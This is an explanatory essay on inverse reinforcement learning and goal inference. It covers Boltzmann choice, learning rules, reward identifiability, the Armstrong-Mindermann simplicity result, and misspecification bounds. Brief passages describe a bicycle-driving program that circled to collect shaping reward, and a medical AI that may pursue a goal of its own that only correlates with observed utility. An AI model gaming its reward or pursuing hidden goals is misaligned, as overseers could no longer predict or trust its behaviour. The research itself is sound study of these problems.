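# Inferring goals under uncertainty about how an agent learns

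## Goals, decision rules and learning rules

Goal inference means working out what people or machines want by looking at what they do. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to untried policies. Computer scientists use it to build machines that pursue what people want without anyone writing the goal down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both traditions and gives examples of each. In one, economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and then calculated the effects of a lower tax on new cars. In another, computer scientists used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery.

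Computer scientists call the task of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is known and the reward function has to be inferred. The reward function represents what the agent wants. Observers can't see it directly, and they can't see the agent's beliefs either, as Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on how such inferences go wrong. In one of their examples, a person travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted something else, perhaps the walk.

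Next time she will know the hours, and her behaviour will change although her taste for coffee has not. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who explores a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. An agent like this is a *learner*, and the party trying to infer her goal is the *observer*. The observer has to assume one rule for how goals produce actions and another for how experience changes those actions. Either assumption may be wrong, and a difference between the rule the observer assumes and the rule the agent follows is a *misspecification*. Even with the right rules, several goals may fit the behaviour equally well however long the observer watches. A goal is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out the goal, ignoring differences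 that do not matter.

### From reward to action

An agent stands in front of a machine with two levers. Lever A gives an apple 80% of the time and a banana otherwise. Lever B gives a banana 80% of the time and an apple otherwise. This example is adapted from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020). A *state* describes the agent's situation, and standing in front of the machine is the only state here. The *actions* are pulling lever A and pulling lever B. In most problems, an action also moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the environment. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

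The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if she takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount rate* γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^k of its face value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. For an agent who will always choose as well as possible from then on, the action values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

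Q\*(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here R is the reward function, and the reward may depend on the next state. For example, someone who likes apples and dislikes bananas might get a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for a banana. Her expected reward from pulling lever A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and from lever B it is −0.6. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machine, so later pulls add the same amount to the value of each lever and don't affect which is higher.

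A *decision rule* turns values into actions. The simplest is to take the action with the highest value every time, but people are not that consistent, and most work on the inverse problem uses *Boltzmann choice* instead:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows she makes fewer mistakes, and at any β above 0, the worse a mistake is for her, the less often she makes it. With β = 2 the apple lover pulls lever A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 1.2)), or 0.92.

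Economists and computer scientists derive this formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain that in econometrics the person always makes the best choice, but her choices look random to an observer who cannot see the momentary tastes that affect them. In the machine-learning version, the agent has a direct preference for randomizing her actions. Both versions give the same choice probabilities if the action values are the same.

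All this supposes that she knows the odds. A newcomer has only estimates of the action values, and her decision rule works on those. She pulls a lever, a fruit drops out, and she revises her estimate of that lever before the next pull. The rule by which she revises it is her *learning rule*. A standard one is Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received and α, between 0 and 1, is the size of the step. For the levers, with each pull judged on its own fruit, the rule reduces to moving the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the latest outcome. Giles and Chan write any learner as a pair of functions, one from her current estimates to a policy and the other from her estimates and latest experience to new estimates. In these terms Boltzmann choice belongs to the first function only. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress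 the point: Boltzmann choice describes an agent's failure to pick the best action, and it contains no account of how she comes to do better. An observer who fits a low β to a beginner is treating ignorance as carelessness.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

To get from behaviour back to the goal, the observer can apply Bayes' rule to each candidate reward function R:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) × P(R) / Σ_R′ P(behaviour | R′) × P(R′)

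P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to R before watching the agent. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal R would behave this way. The denominator only makes the posterior probabilities of all the possible goals add up to one.

Ramachandran and Amir put the problem in this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They model each action as a Boltzmann choice over Q\* and multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions to get the likelihood. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise her total reward, which rules out random exploratory moves, and that her policy does not change over time. She may have learned the policy by reinforcement learning, but she finished learning before the observer started watching. Because her policy is fixed, each action depends only on the goal and the present state, so the probabilities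 can simply be multiplied.

The multiplication still works for a learner, but every factor has to be computed from the estimates she held at that moment. Giles and Chan's procedure keeps one simulated learner for each candidate goal. The observer calculates how probable the next stretch of real behaviour was under each simulated learner's current estimates, and updates the probability of that learner's goal. Each simulated learner then revises its estimates by the assumed learning rule, a step that a fixed policy does not need. The observer saw the apple but not what it was worth, so each revision uses the reward that the apple would have brought under that simulated learner's candidate goal. The simulated learners' estimates diverge as experience accumulates.

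Bayes' rule does not favour any model of the agent over another. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as a strength of the method, because the observer can use any model and only the likelihood changes. It is also the method's weak point, since the calculation gives a well-defined probability even when the model is wrong.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

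An observer can ignore differences between reward functions that never affect what an agent does. Some differences, however, have no effect in the environment where the observer is watching but could change the agent's behavior in another.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best. It can change how often a Boltzmann chooser takes that action, because her choice probabilities depend on the rewards multiplied by β. Doubling the apple lover's rewards raises her probability of pulling lever A from 0.92 to 0.99, as doubling β would. An observer can therefore infer the scale of the rewards from her behaviour if β is known, but not otherwise.

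Adding a constant to every reward does not change which course of action is best in a task that never ends, because every course of action gains the same total. In a task that can end, it can change which is best. For example, an agent that receives a reward of −1 for each step in a maze does best by getting out. If 2 is added to each reward, the agent receives 1 per step and does best by staying in.

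The remaining case is *potential-based shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, set to zero in any state that ends the task, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for R gives the Bellman equation for R′, so the new action values are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between their values stay the same. Boltzmann choice depends only on those gaps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this kind of shaping preserves the best policy, and that without more knowledge of the environment, no other change except positive rescaling is guaranteed to do so.

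Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a bicycle that receives 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move. If each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 and the move back loses only 1, so the bicycle can accumulate reward forever by going back and forth. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back also loses 3, and a round trip loses 2 overall, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported this kind of problem in a bicycle-driving program, which circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because they had rewarded progress towards the goal and had not penalised driving away from it.

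Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave each kind of behaviour the same. The behaviour of an agent who never errs reveals little about her reward function, because every reward function that ranks the same actions highest fits equally well. A Boltzmann chooser with a known β reveals more, because the frequency of her mistakes depends on how much reward she loses by each one. Her complete policy determines the reward function up to potential-based shaping and a change that Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

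Redistribution can mislead an observer who lets the reward depend on the lever as well as the fruit. Suppose an apple from lever A is worth 0.5 to someone and a banana from it is worth 1. She values that lever at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as the apple lover does, although she prefers the banana. If they also agree about lever B, the observer cannot tell them apart, however many pulls he sees. Now somebody restocks lever A so that it gives bananas 80% of the time. Its value falls to −0.6 for the apple lover and rises to 0.9 for the other person. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward under the new ones. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the state that follows, so this particular freedom disappears if a fruit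 must be worth the same from either lever.

Some ambiguity remains even when the reward takes a simpler form and depends only on the state and the action. The shaping term then has to contain an average of Φ over the next states, and that average uses the original environment's transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that rewards differing by such a term predict the same behaviour in the original environment but different behaviour once the probabilities change. Watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can therefore resolve the ambiguity, according to results that Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily vary the mass or friction of the objects that a demonstrator handles.

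These equivalences can also fail while an agent is learning, even in a single environment. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates and choose actions with identical probabilities at every step. So two learners that start from the same estimates, one with shaping rewards and one without, can behave differently before reaching the same final policy. An observer who knows the starting estimates can use that difference to learn about the reward, but without them the observer cannot tell whether the behavior comes from shaping rewards or from different starting estimates.

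### Two pulls

A person pulls lever A, gets an apple, and then pulls lever B. An observer knows how likely each lever is to give an apple or a banana, and starts out thinking it equally likely that her goal is to get apples (apple +1, banana −1) or to avoid them (apple −1, banana +1). Lever A gives an apple with probability 0.8 under both goals, so that probability cancels when the observer compares them, and only her pulls are evidence about which goal she has.

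Suppose first that she knows the odds too and follows a fixed policy, Boltzmann choice with β = 2. If she likes apples, she pulls A with probability 0.92 and B with probability 0.08, so the two pulls together have probability 0.92 × 0.08. If she dislikes apples, the two probabilities swap and their product is the same. The probability that she dislikes apples therefore stays at 0.50.

Now suppose that she has never seen the machine. Both her estimates start at zero, so her first pull is a coin toss under either goal. After the apple she moves her estimate of lever A halfway to the outcome. If she likes apples, that estimate is now 0.5 while lever B still stands at 0, and Boltzmann choice with β = 2 gives a switch to B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27. If she dislikes apples, the estimate for A is −0.5 and the probability of a switch is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. Bayes' rule then gives

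P(dislikes apples) = (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

where the first 0.5 in each product is the prior and the second is the random first pull.

The answer depends on the starting estimates as well as the step size. If she starts by expecting −2 from either lever, even an apple she dislikes is better than she expected and raises her estimate for lever A to −1.5. An apple she likes raises it to −0.5. She then switches with probability 0.27 if she dislikes apples and 0.05 if she likes them, so after she switches, the probability that she dislikes them is 0.85. For the person with the fixed policy, the corresponding change, adding 2 to every reward, would have made no difference.

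Another kind of newcomer wants variety. She too makes her first pull at random, but a fruit she likes satisfies her for the moment, so she switches levers with probability 0.7 after a fruit she likes and 0.4 after one she dislikes. Her rule changes the policy directly, without intermediate estimates. The random first pull cancels as before, and the probability of dislike is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) = 0.36.

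| Assumed rule | Probability of the two pulls if she likes apples | If she dislikes apples | Resulting probability of dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds, fixed policy | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.50 |
| Learns from zero, moving halfway | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Seeks variety | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Two observers who start with the same prior over the same two candidate goals, and see the same two pulls, can reach opposite conclusions if they make different assumptions about the agent. An observer who assumes she is a learner takes her switch as a sign that the apple disappointed her, and puts the odds that she dislikes apples at nearly three to one. If the observer instead assumes she seeks variety, the switch suggests that she liked the apple, with odds of seven to four.

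## Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

The two observers at the lever machine disagreed because each assumed a different rule for how the person chooses and learns. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who assumes no rule cannot determine both the rule and the person's goal from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

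### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a policy into a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything that determines how a person acts on her reward function, including how she works out the value of her actions, her decision rule, her biases and her false beliefs. For simplicity, the policy π picks a single action in each state. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

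Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. For example, someone who always pulls lever A, which mostly gives apples, may like apples and choose well. She may also dislike apples and choose as badly as possible, or not care about fruit and pull A out of habit.

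Watching her in more environments can narrow down a set of equivalent reward functions, but it doesn't help here, because a planner can return, for each environment, whatever she does there. Bayes' rule doesn't help either. To find the probability of her behaviour given a goal, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The observer therefore needs a prior over planners, P(p), before the calculation can start.

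### Three pairs that fit any policy

A preference for simple explanations does not supply the prior needed to infer a goal from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by constructing, for any policy, three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit it but are implausible as accounts of what a person wants.

The *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the reward, and its partner is a reward of zero everywhere. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its partner gives 1 to whatever action π takes in a state and 0 to every other action. The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its partner is the greedy planner's reward function with the sign reversed. For the person who always pulls lever A, the pairs look like this:

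| Planner | Reward for pulling A | Reward for pulling B | Reward she loses per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: pulls A regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the indifferent and greedy planners, nobody ever makes a mistake. If a woman runs for a train and misses it, the indifferent planner implies that she wanted nothing, and the greedy planner implies that she wanted to run and miss it. Under the anti-greedy planner, everything she does is a mistake.

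### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Given any compatible pair, a program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

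A program for the policy also needs only a short addition to become a program for any of the three pairs, such as "ignore the reward and do π" or "give 1 for doing π". So

K(indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Putting the two together, each of the three pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.

For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) gives the same policy as the true pair (p, R), and the programs for the two pairs differ only by two minus signs. If the observer chooses (−p, −R), a machine built to help the agent will work for the exact opposite of what the agent wants.

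The small constants depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a contrived language, the whole program for the true pair could be the single character "0". Even small constants matter because a common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so twenty extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. If the true pair happened to be the shortest way to generate the policy, such a prior might still be enough to identify it.

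Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that the true pair is much more complex than the policy, and they support this with informal arguments instead of a proof. In anchoring experiments, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy records what people pay, but the true pair must also specify how much of each payment is error. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In experiments on a well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing arguments for the other side.

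This is the weakest part of the case, because human behaviour is so complex that a complex true pair might still be its shortest description, especially if brains work by pursuing goals. The proofs do show that the descriptions given by rival pairs are always shorter than the true pair's or only slightly longer, and that their order may depend on the choice of language.

This argument against relying on simplicity to infer goals doesn't carry over to physics. A physicist could describe the universe as an empty void plus a law that lists every event, but physicists don't give up on simplicity because of that. Every compatible pair of planner and reward function makes the same predictions about what a person will do, so an observer who only wants to predict her can use any of them. But an assistant keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so it matters a great deal which pair the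 observer chose.

Changing the measure of complexity does not remove the problem. A penalty for running time does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner seems slower because it has to check the reward of every action, but it can avoid this if it receives the reward function as a program, recognises π inside it and runs π once. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could meet this requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

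### The cost of not knowing the goal

Suppose an assistant has to act for someone whose goal could be anything. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for her true goal. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Under some possible goal, the assistant's policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake available. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann applied the result to inferred goals.

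The lever example shows why this holds. Suppose the assistant pulls lever A with probability q. Lever A is worth 0.6 to an apple lover and lever B is worth −0.6, so the assistant loses 1.2 × (1 − q) per pull if she likes apples. If she dislikes them, it loses 1.2 × q. The two losses always add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or more. Tossing a coin for each pull makes both losses 0.6, which is the best the assistant can guarantee. Everitt and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, by pairing every reward function with its reverse. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an even simpler case, in which an agent moves between two states and doesn't know which one carries a reward. Alternating between them loses half of the attainable value either way, and no other policy has a better worst case.

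The bound applies only to the worst case. An assistant that is 95% sure she likes apples can pull lever A every time and lose 0.06 per pull on average. But that confidence can't come from her behaviour alone, because the reversed goal fits her behaviour equally well.

### When the planner also learns

The theorem already covers learners, because a state can include everything that has happened to the person so far. Her policy then specifies which lever she would pull after every possible sequence of pulls and fruits. In practice, an observer sees only one of these sequences, because the person learns to use the machine only once.

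A learner's planner contains both a decision rule and a learning rule. If both are unconstrained, any goal fits her behaviour, because her "estimates" can be a record of her history and the decision rule can look up what she does next. Knowing the decision rule is not enough either. If she follows Boltzmann choice with β = 2, changes in her choice probabilities reveal how the gap between her estimates changes. But for any goal, some learning rule that draws on her history would produce the same changes in the gap.

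If the observer knows the learning rule but not the decision rule, additional observations start to exclude goals. Suppose the agent's estimates start at zero and she moves the estimate for a lever halfway to each outcome. If she wanted nothing, her estimates would stay at zero, and a decision rule that depends only on them would always give the same probability of pulling each lever. So if those probabilities change, she must want something, which excludes the zero reward. The observations don't exclude the reversed goal, because an agent with the opposite tastes would have the same estimates with the signs reversed, and would pull the same levers if she preferred the lower estimate. To exclude that goal, the observer has to assume that people prefer what they expect to be better.

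A learner may also misperceive the results of her actions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a learner who chooses between levers that pay out with fixed but unknown probabilities. Before each pull she draws a plausible payout rate for each lever from her current beliefs, and then she pulls the lever with the highest draw. She registers a win as a win with probability u, and a loss as a win with probability v. To her, a lever that pays with probability μ looks like one that pays with probability

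ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that her pulls follow the same distribution as those of an accurate learner whose levers pay with probability ν. An observer who sees the pulls but not the payouts can only guess which of the two he is watching. If u = 0 and v = 1, she always mistakes wins for losses and losses for wins. Levers that pay 80% and 20% of the time look to her like levers that pay 20% and 80%, so she comes to prefer the worse one, as someone who wanted to lose would.

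Intervening can help an observer detect some biases. People with confirmation bias discount losses on a lever they already believe in. If the observer forces that lever to lose many times in a row, an accurate learner gives it up, while a biased one keeps pulling it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced losses brings the observer's error below any chosen level, provided the learner was confident enough at the start. The test can't detect someone who overlooks some wins but registers every loss correctly, because she learns from forced losses just as an accurate learner does. The observer therefore has to know what kind of bias to test for.

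### Assumptions about people

People often agree about one another's goals. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. Her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. Her call fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

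Economists also need something besides behaviour to infer a person's goals. Rawat and Rust explain that a policy does not jointly determine a person's rewards, discount rate and beliefs. But sometimes the rewards are obvious. When a player is serving, for example, an economist can set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, then use the player's choices to estimate their beliefs.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether assumptions of this kind are enough to recover goals. They simulated six types of agent moving around a grid with rewards on seven squares. One type planned perfectly. The others gave in to temptation or took detours to avoid it, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping sideways. Each type also had a noisy version that followed Boltzmann choice. The observer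 modelled the agent's planning with a neural network that took a map and a set of rewards and returned a policy. The observer could then infer an agent's rewards by adjusting the rewards given to the network until its policy matched the agent's.

In one method, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards before using it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no true rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. Both methods assume that an agent plans in the same way in every task. To score them, Shah and colleagues calculated how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. For the agent that planned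 perfectly, they found:

| Observer's planner | Share of attainable reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts as a near-perfect planner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network without any assumption about the agent's competence predicted its moves best and recovered almost nothing of its goal. This is what the theorem would lead one to expect: good predictions are no sign that the observer has found the right goal. (The percentages for predicted moves are low partly because several moves are often equally good.)

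Shah and colleagues concluded that the observer loses more by replacing an exact calculation with a network than he gains by learning the agent's biases. Their results support this for all six noise-free agents. Across all twelve agents, however, the network trained on known rewards averaged 89.5% and the exact calculation 71.9%, because the exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy agents.

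*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The network recovered nearly all of the attainable reward from every type of agent in the same test. It also learned what a simulated robot arm should do with an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal. An arm trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

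The method works only if the behaviour it interprets comes from the same distribution as its training data. A learner's behaviour changes as she learns, so those data would have to include people at the same stage of learning. Researchers also have to know the true rewards in the training tasks. They can set these in a simulation, but for real people they would have to rely on what people say they want or on a normative assumption.

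### Predicting choices in a changed environment

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent has some internal model of cause and effect and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer sees the outcomes of every decision, including the utility Y, a number between 0 and 1. The observer then tries to predict which decisions the agent will reject once a variable Z is fixed at the value z.

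In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Before, 40% of patients had that level naturally. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 for half. The observer has no evidence of what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The AI may expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients had had that level naturally, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would have been 80% to 100% and 40% to 60%, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

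In general, the observer can rule out a decision d\* if the lowest value that the agent could expect from some other decision d is above the highest value that it could expect from d\*:

E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) − ( E_d\*[Y | z] P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z) ) > 0

Here P_d(z) is the probability that Z had the value z without any intervention when the agent chose d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. If the agent also sees some context c before it decides, the observer has evidence about only some of the cases that would show that context once Z is fixed. For decision d, the share could be as low as

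w_d = P_d(c, z) / (1 − P_d(z) + P_d(c, z))

and the observer can rule out d\* if

w_d × E_d[Y | c, z] + w_d\* × (1 − E_d\*[Y | c, z]) > 1

Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound is exact. If the condition fails for every alternative d, some internal model that fits all of the agent's past behaviour would make d\* at least as good as the alternatives. Evidence from several environments can narrow the range. But past behaviour rules out nothing if the agent learns only that something about Z has changed and the observer does not know how the agent interprets the change.

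Weaker assumptions widen the range. In the medical example, treatment 1's expected advantage over treatment 0 could be as low as −0.4. If the AI's beliefs are only approximately correct, with an error of up to 0.1 in total probability, the advantage could be as low as −0.55. The AI may also be pursuing a goal of its own that only correlates with the utility the observer sees. If at least 90% of the observed successes are also successes under the AI's own goal, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how that goal relates to the observed utility, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about which treatment it will choose.

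## How far an error in the decision rule carries

An observer cannot infer what an agent wants without assuming something about how the agent chooses. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann choice rule, which is at best nearly right. The effect of the error in this rule is easiest to see when the agent has finished learning, because her policy stays the same while the observer watches.

### Measuring the error

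In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study an observer who assumes that an agent follows one planner, f, when the agent follows another, g. Given a reward function R, the agent therefore adopts the policy g(R) instead of f(R). If the agent's reward function is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and infers a reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*).

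Subtracting R\* from R_h is a poor way to measure the mistake. Doubling every reward can produce a large difference without changing which policy is best, and reversing a set of tiny rewards produces a small difference but makes the worst policy the best. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that depends on how the two reward functions rank policies. From all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential-based shaping or S′-redistribution, they take the one with the smallest Euclidean length and divide it by that length to get s(R). The distance is then

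d(R₁, R₂) = ½ × ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance d is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an observer who can only guarantee an error below 0.5 may be doing little better than guessing. The distance also limits how much harm an assistant can do. If the assistant switches to a policy that is at least as good as the old one under R_h, the reward it loses under R\*, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of d.

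Skalse and Abate call f *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. The inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε. The observer would also be within ε if f were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g produces, so the agent never does anything that the observer considers impossible.
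- f and g are different functions.

An observer who assumes the agent always takes the best action fails the second condition when ε is small, except in an environment with one state and two actions. Reward functions that agree on the best policy can still rank the other policies differently.

Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer assumes Boltzmann choice, f is ε-robust to g exactly when the agent behaves like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward function differs from hers by at most ε. The same holds if the agent directly prefers to randomize her actions.

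### A wrong temperature

Boltzmann choice depends on the rewards multiplied by β, the *inverse temperature*. Suppose β is 1.5 for the apple lover at the lever machine, but the observer assumes 2. She pulls lever A with probability 0.86, and the observer concludes that an apple is worth 0.75 to her and a banana −0.75, instead of 1 and −1. All the rewards shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of policies is still right and the distance is 0. Skalse and Abate proved in an earlier paper that this is true for any two values of β, provided that a single β applies to all her choices. If she is more careful in some situations than in others, the rewards shrink by different factors and the ranking can change.

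An assistant that simply takes the best action according to the inferred rewards loses nothing in this example. An assistant that also randomizes does lose something, because it acts as if the choice mattered less than it does. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues put a limit on this loss. They score a policy by its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to its entropy divided by the β that the observer assumes. If the person's true value is β_E, the loss that remains after unlimited demonstrations is at most

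(β_E / β − 1)² × S

where S measures how sensitive the best policy is to the size of the rewards, in the environment where it is most sensitive. In the lever example, S is 0.22 and the relative mismatch is 0.25, so the limit is 0.014 per pull. The actual loss is 0.009. If her true β were 1.75, the mismatch would be half as large, the limit would fall to 0.003 and the actual loss to 0.002.

The bound assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the mismatch is small. More demonstrations only make the observer more certain of the rescaled rewards, so they don't remove the loss.

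### A wrong discount rate or a wrong map

Errors in the discount rate are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount rate differs even slightly from the agent's, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. This holds for perfect planners and Boltzmann choosers in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Discount rates are also hard to measure, and published estimates for people vary widely.

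Suppose Ann and Beth can each go straight home, which is worth 0, or go to a party first. Ann gets a reward of 1 from the party and nothing afterwards. Beth gets 37 from the party and −40 from a hangover one step later. Both have a discount rate of 0.9, so the party is worth 1 to Ann and 37 − 0.9 × 40 = 1 to Beth, and they go equally often. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.95 sees the same behaviour from both, so infers the same reward function for both. But at a rate of 0.95, Beth's rewards make the party worth 37 − 0.95 × 40 = −1, the opposite of its value to Ann. Opposite reward functions are at distance 1, so the inferred function must be at least 0.5 away from either Ann's or Beth's.

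Beth's rewards differ from Ann's by potential-based shaping, which cancels out only at the discount rate used to construct it. The closer another rate is to that one, the larger the rewards must be for the remainder to reverse a choice. If the observer assumed 0.901 instead of 0.95, Beth would need a reward of 1,801 from the party and −2,000 from the hangover. An observer who knew that nothing could matter that much to her could rule out such rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions for this reason, but they warn that the true one must remain among them.

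The same kind of problem arises if the observer is wrong about how the agent thinks the environment works. In the restocked lever example, the apple lover and someone with quite different rewards valued lever A equally while it gave mostly apples, but not once it gave mostly bananas. If both expect mostly apples but the observer believes they expect mostly bananas, he draws the same conclusion about both. Yet one of them would dislike a lever that gave mostly bananas, and the other would like it. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in the assumed transition probabilities, however small, again rules out a guarantee below 0.5.

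### Agents who barely care

Skalse and Abate also consider an observer whose assumed probability for each action is within some small amount δ of the true one, for every possible reward function. They prove that for any decision rule in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including Boltzmann choice, this doesn't guarantee an error below 1, the largest possible.

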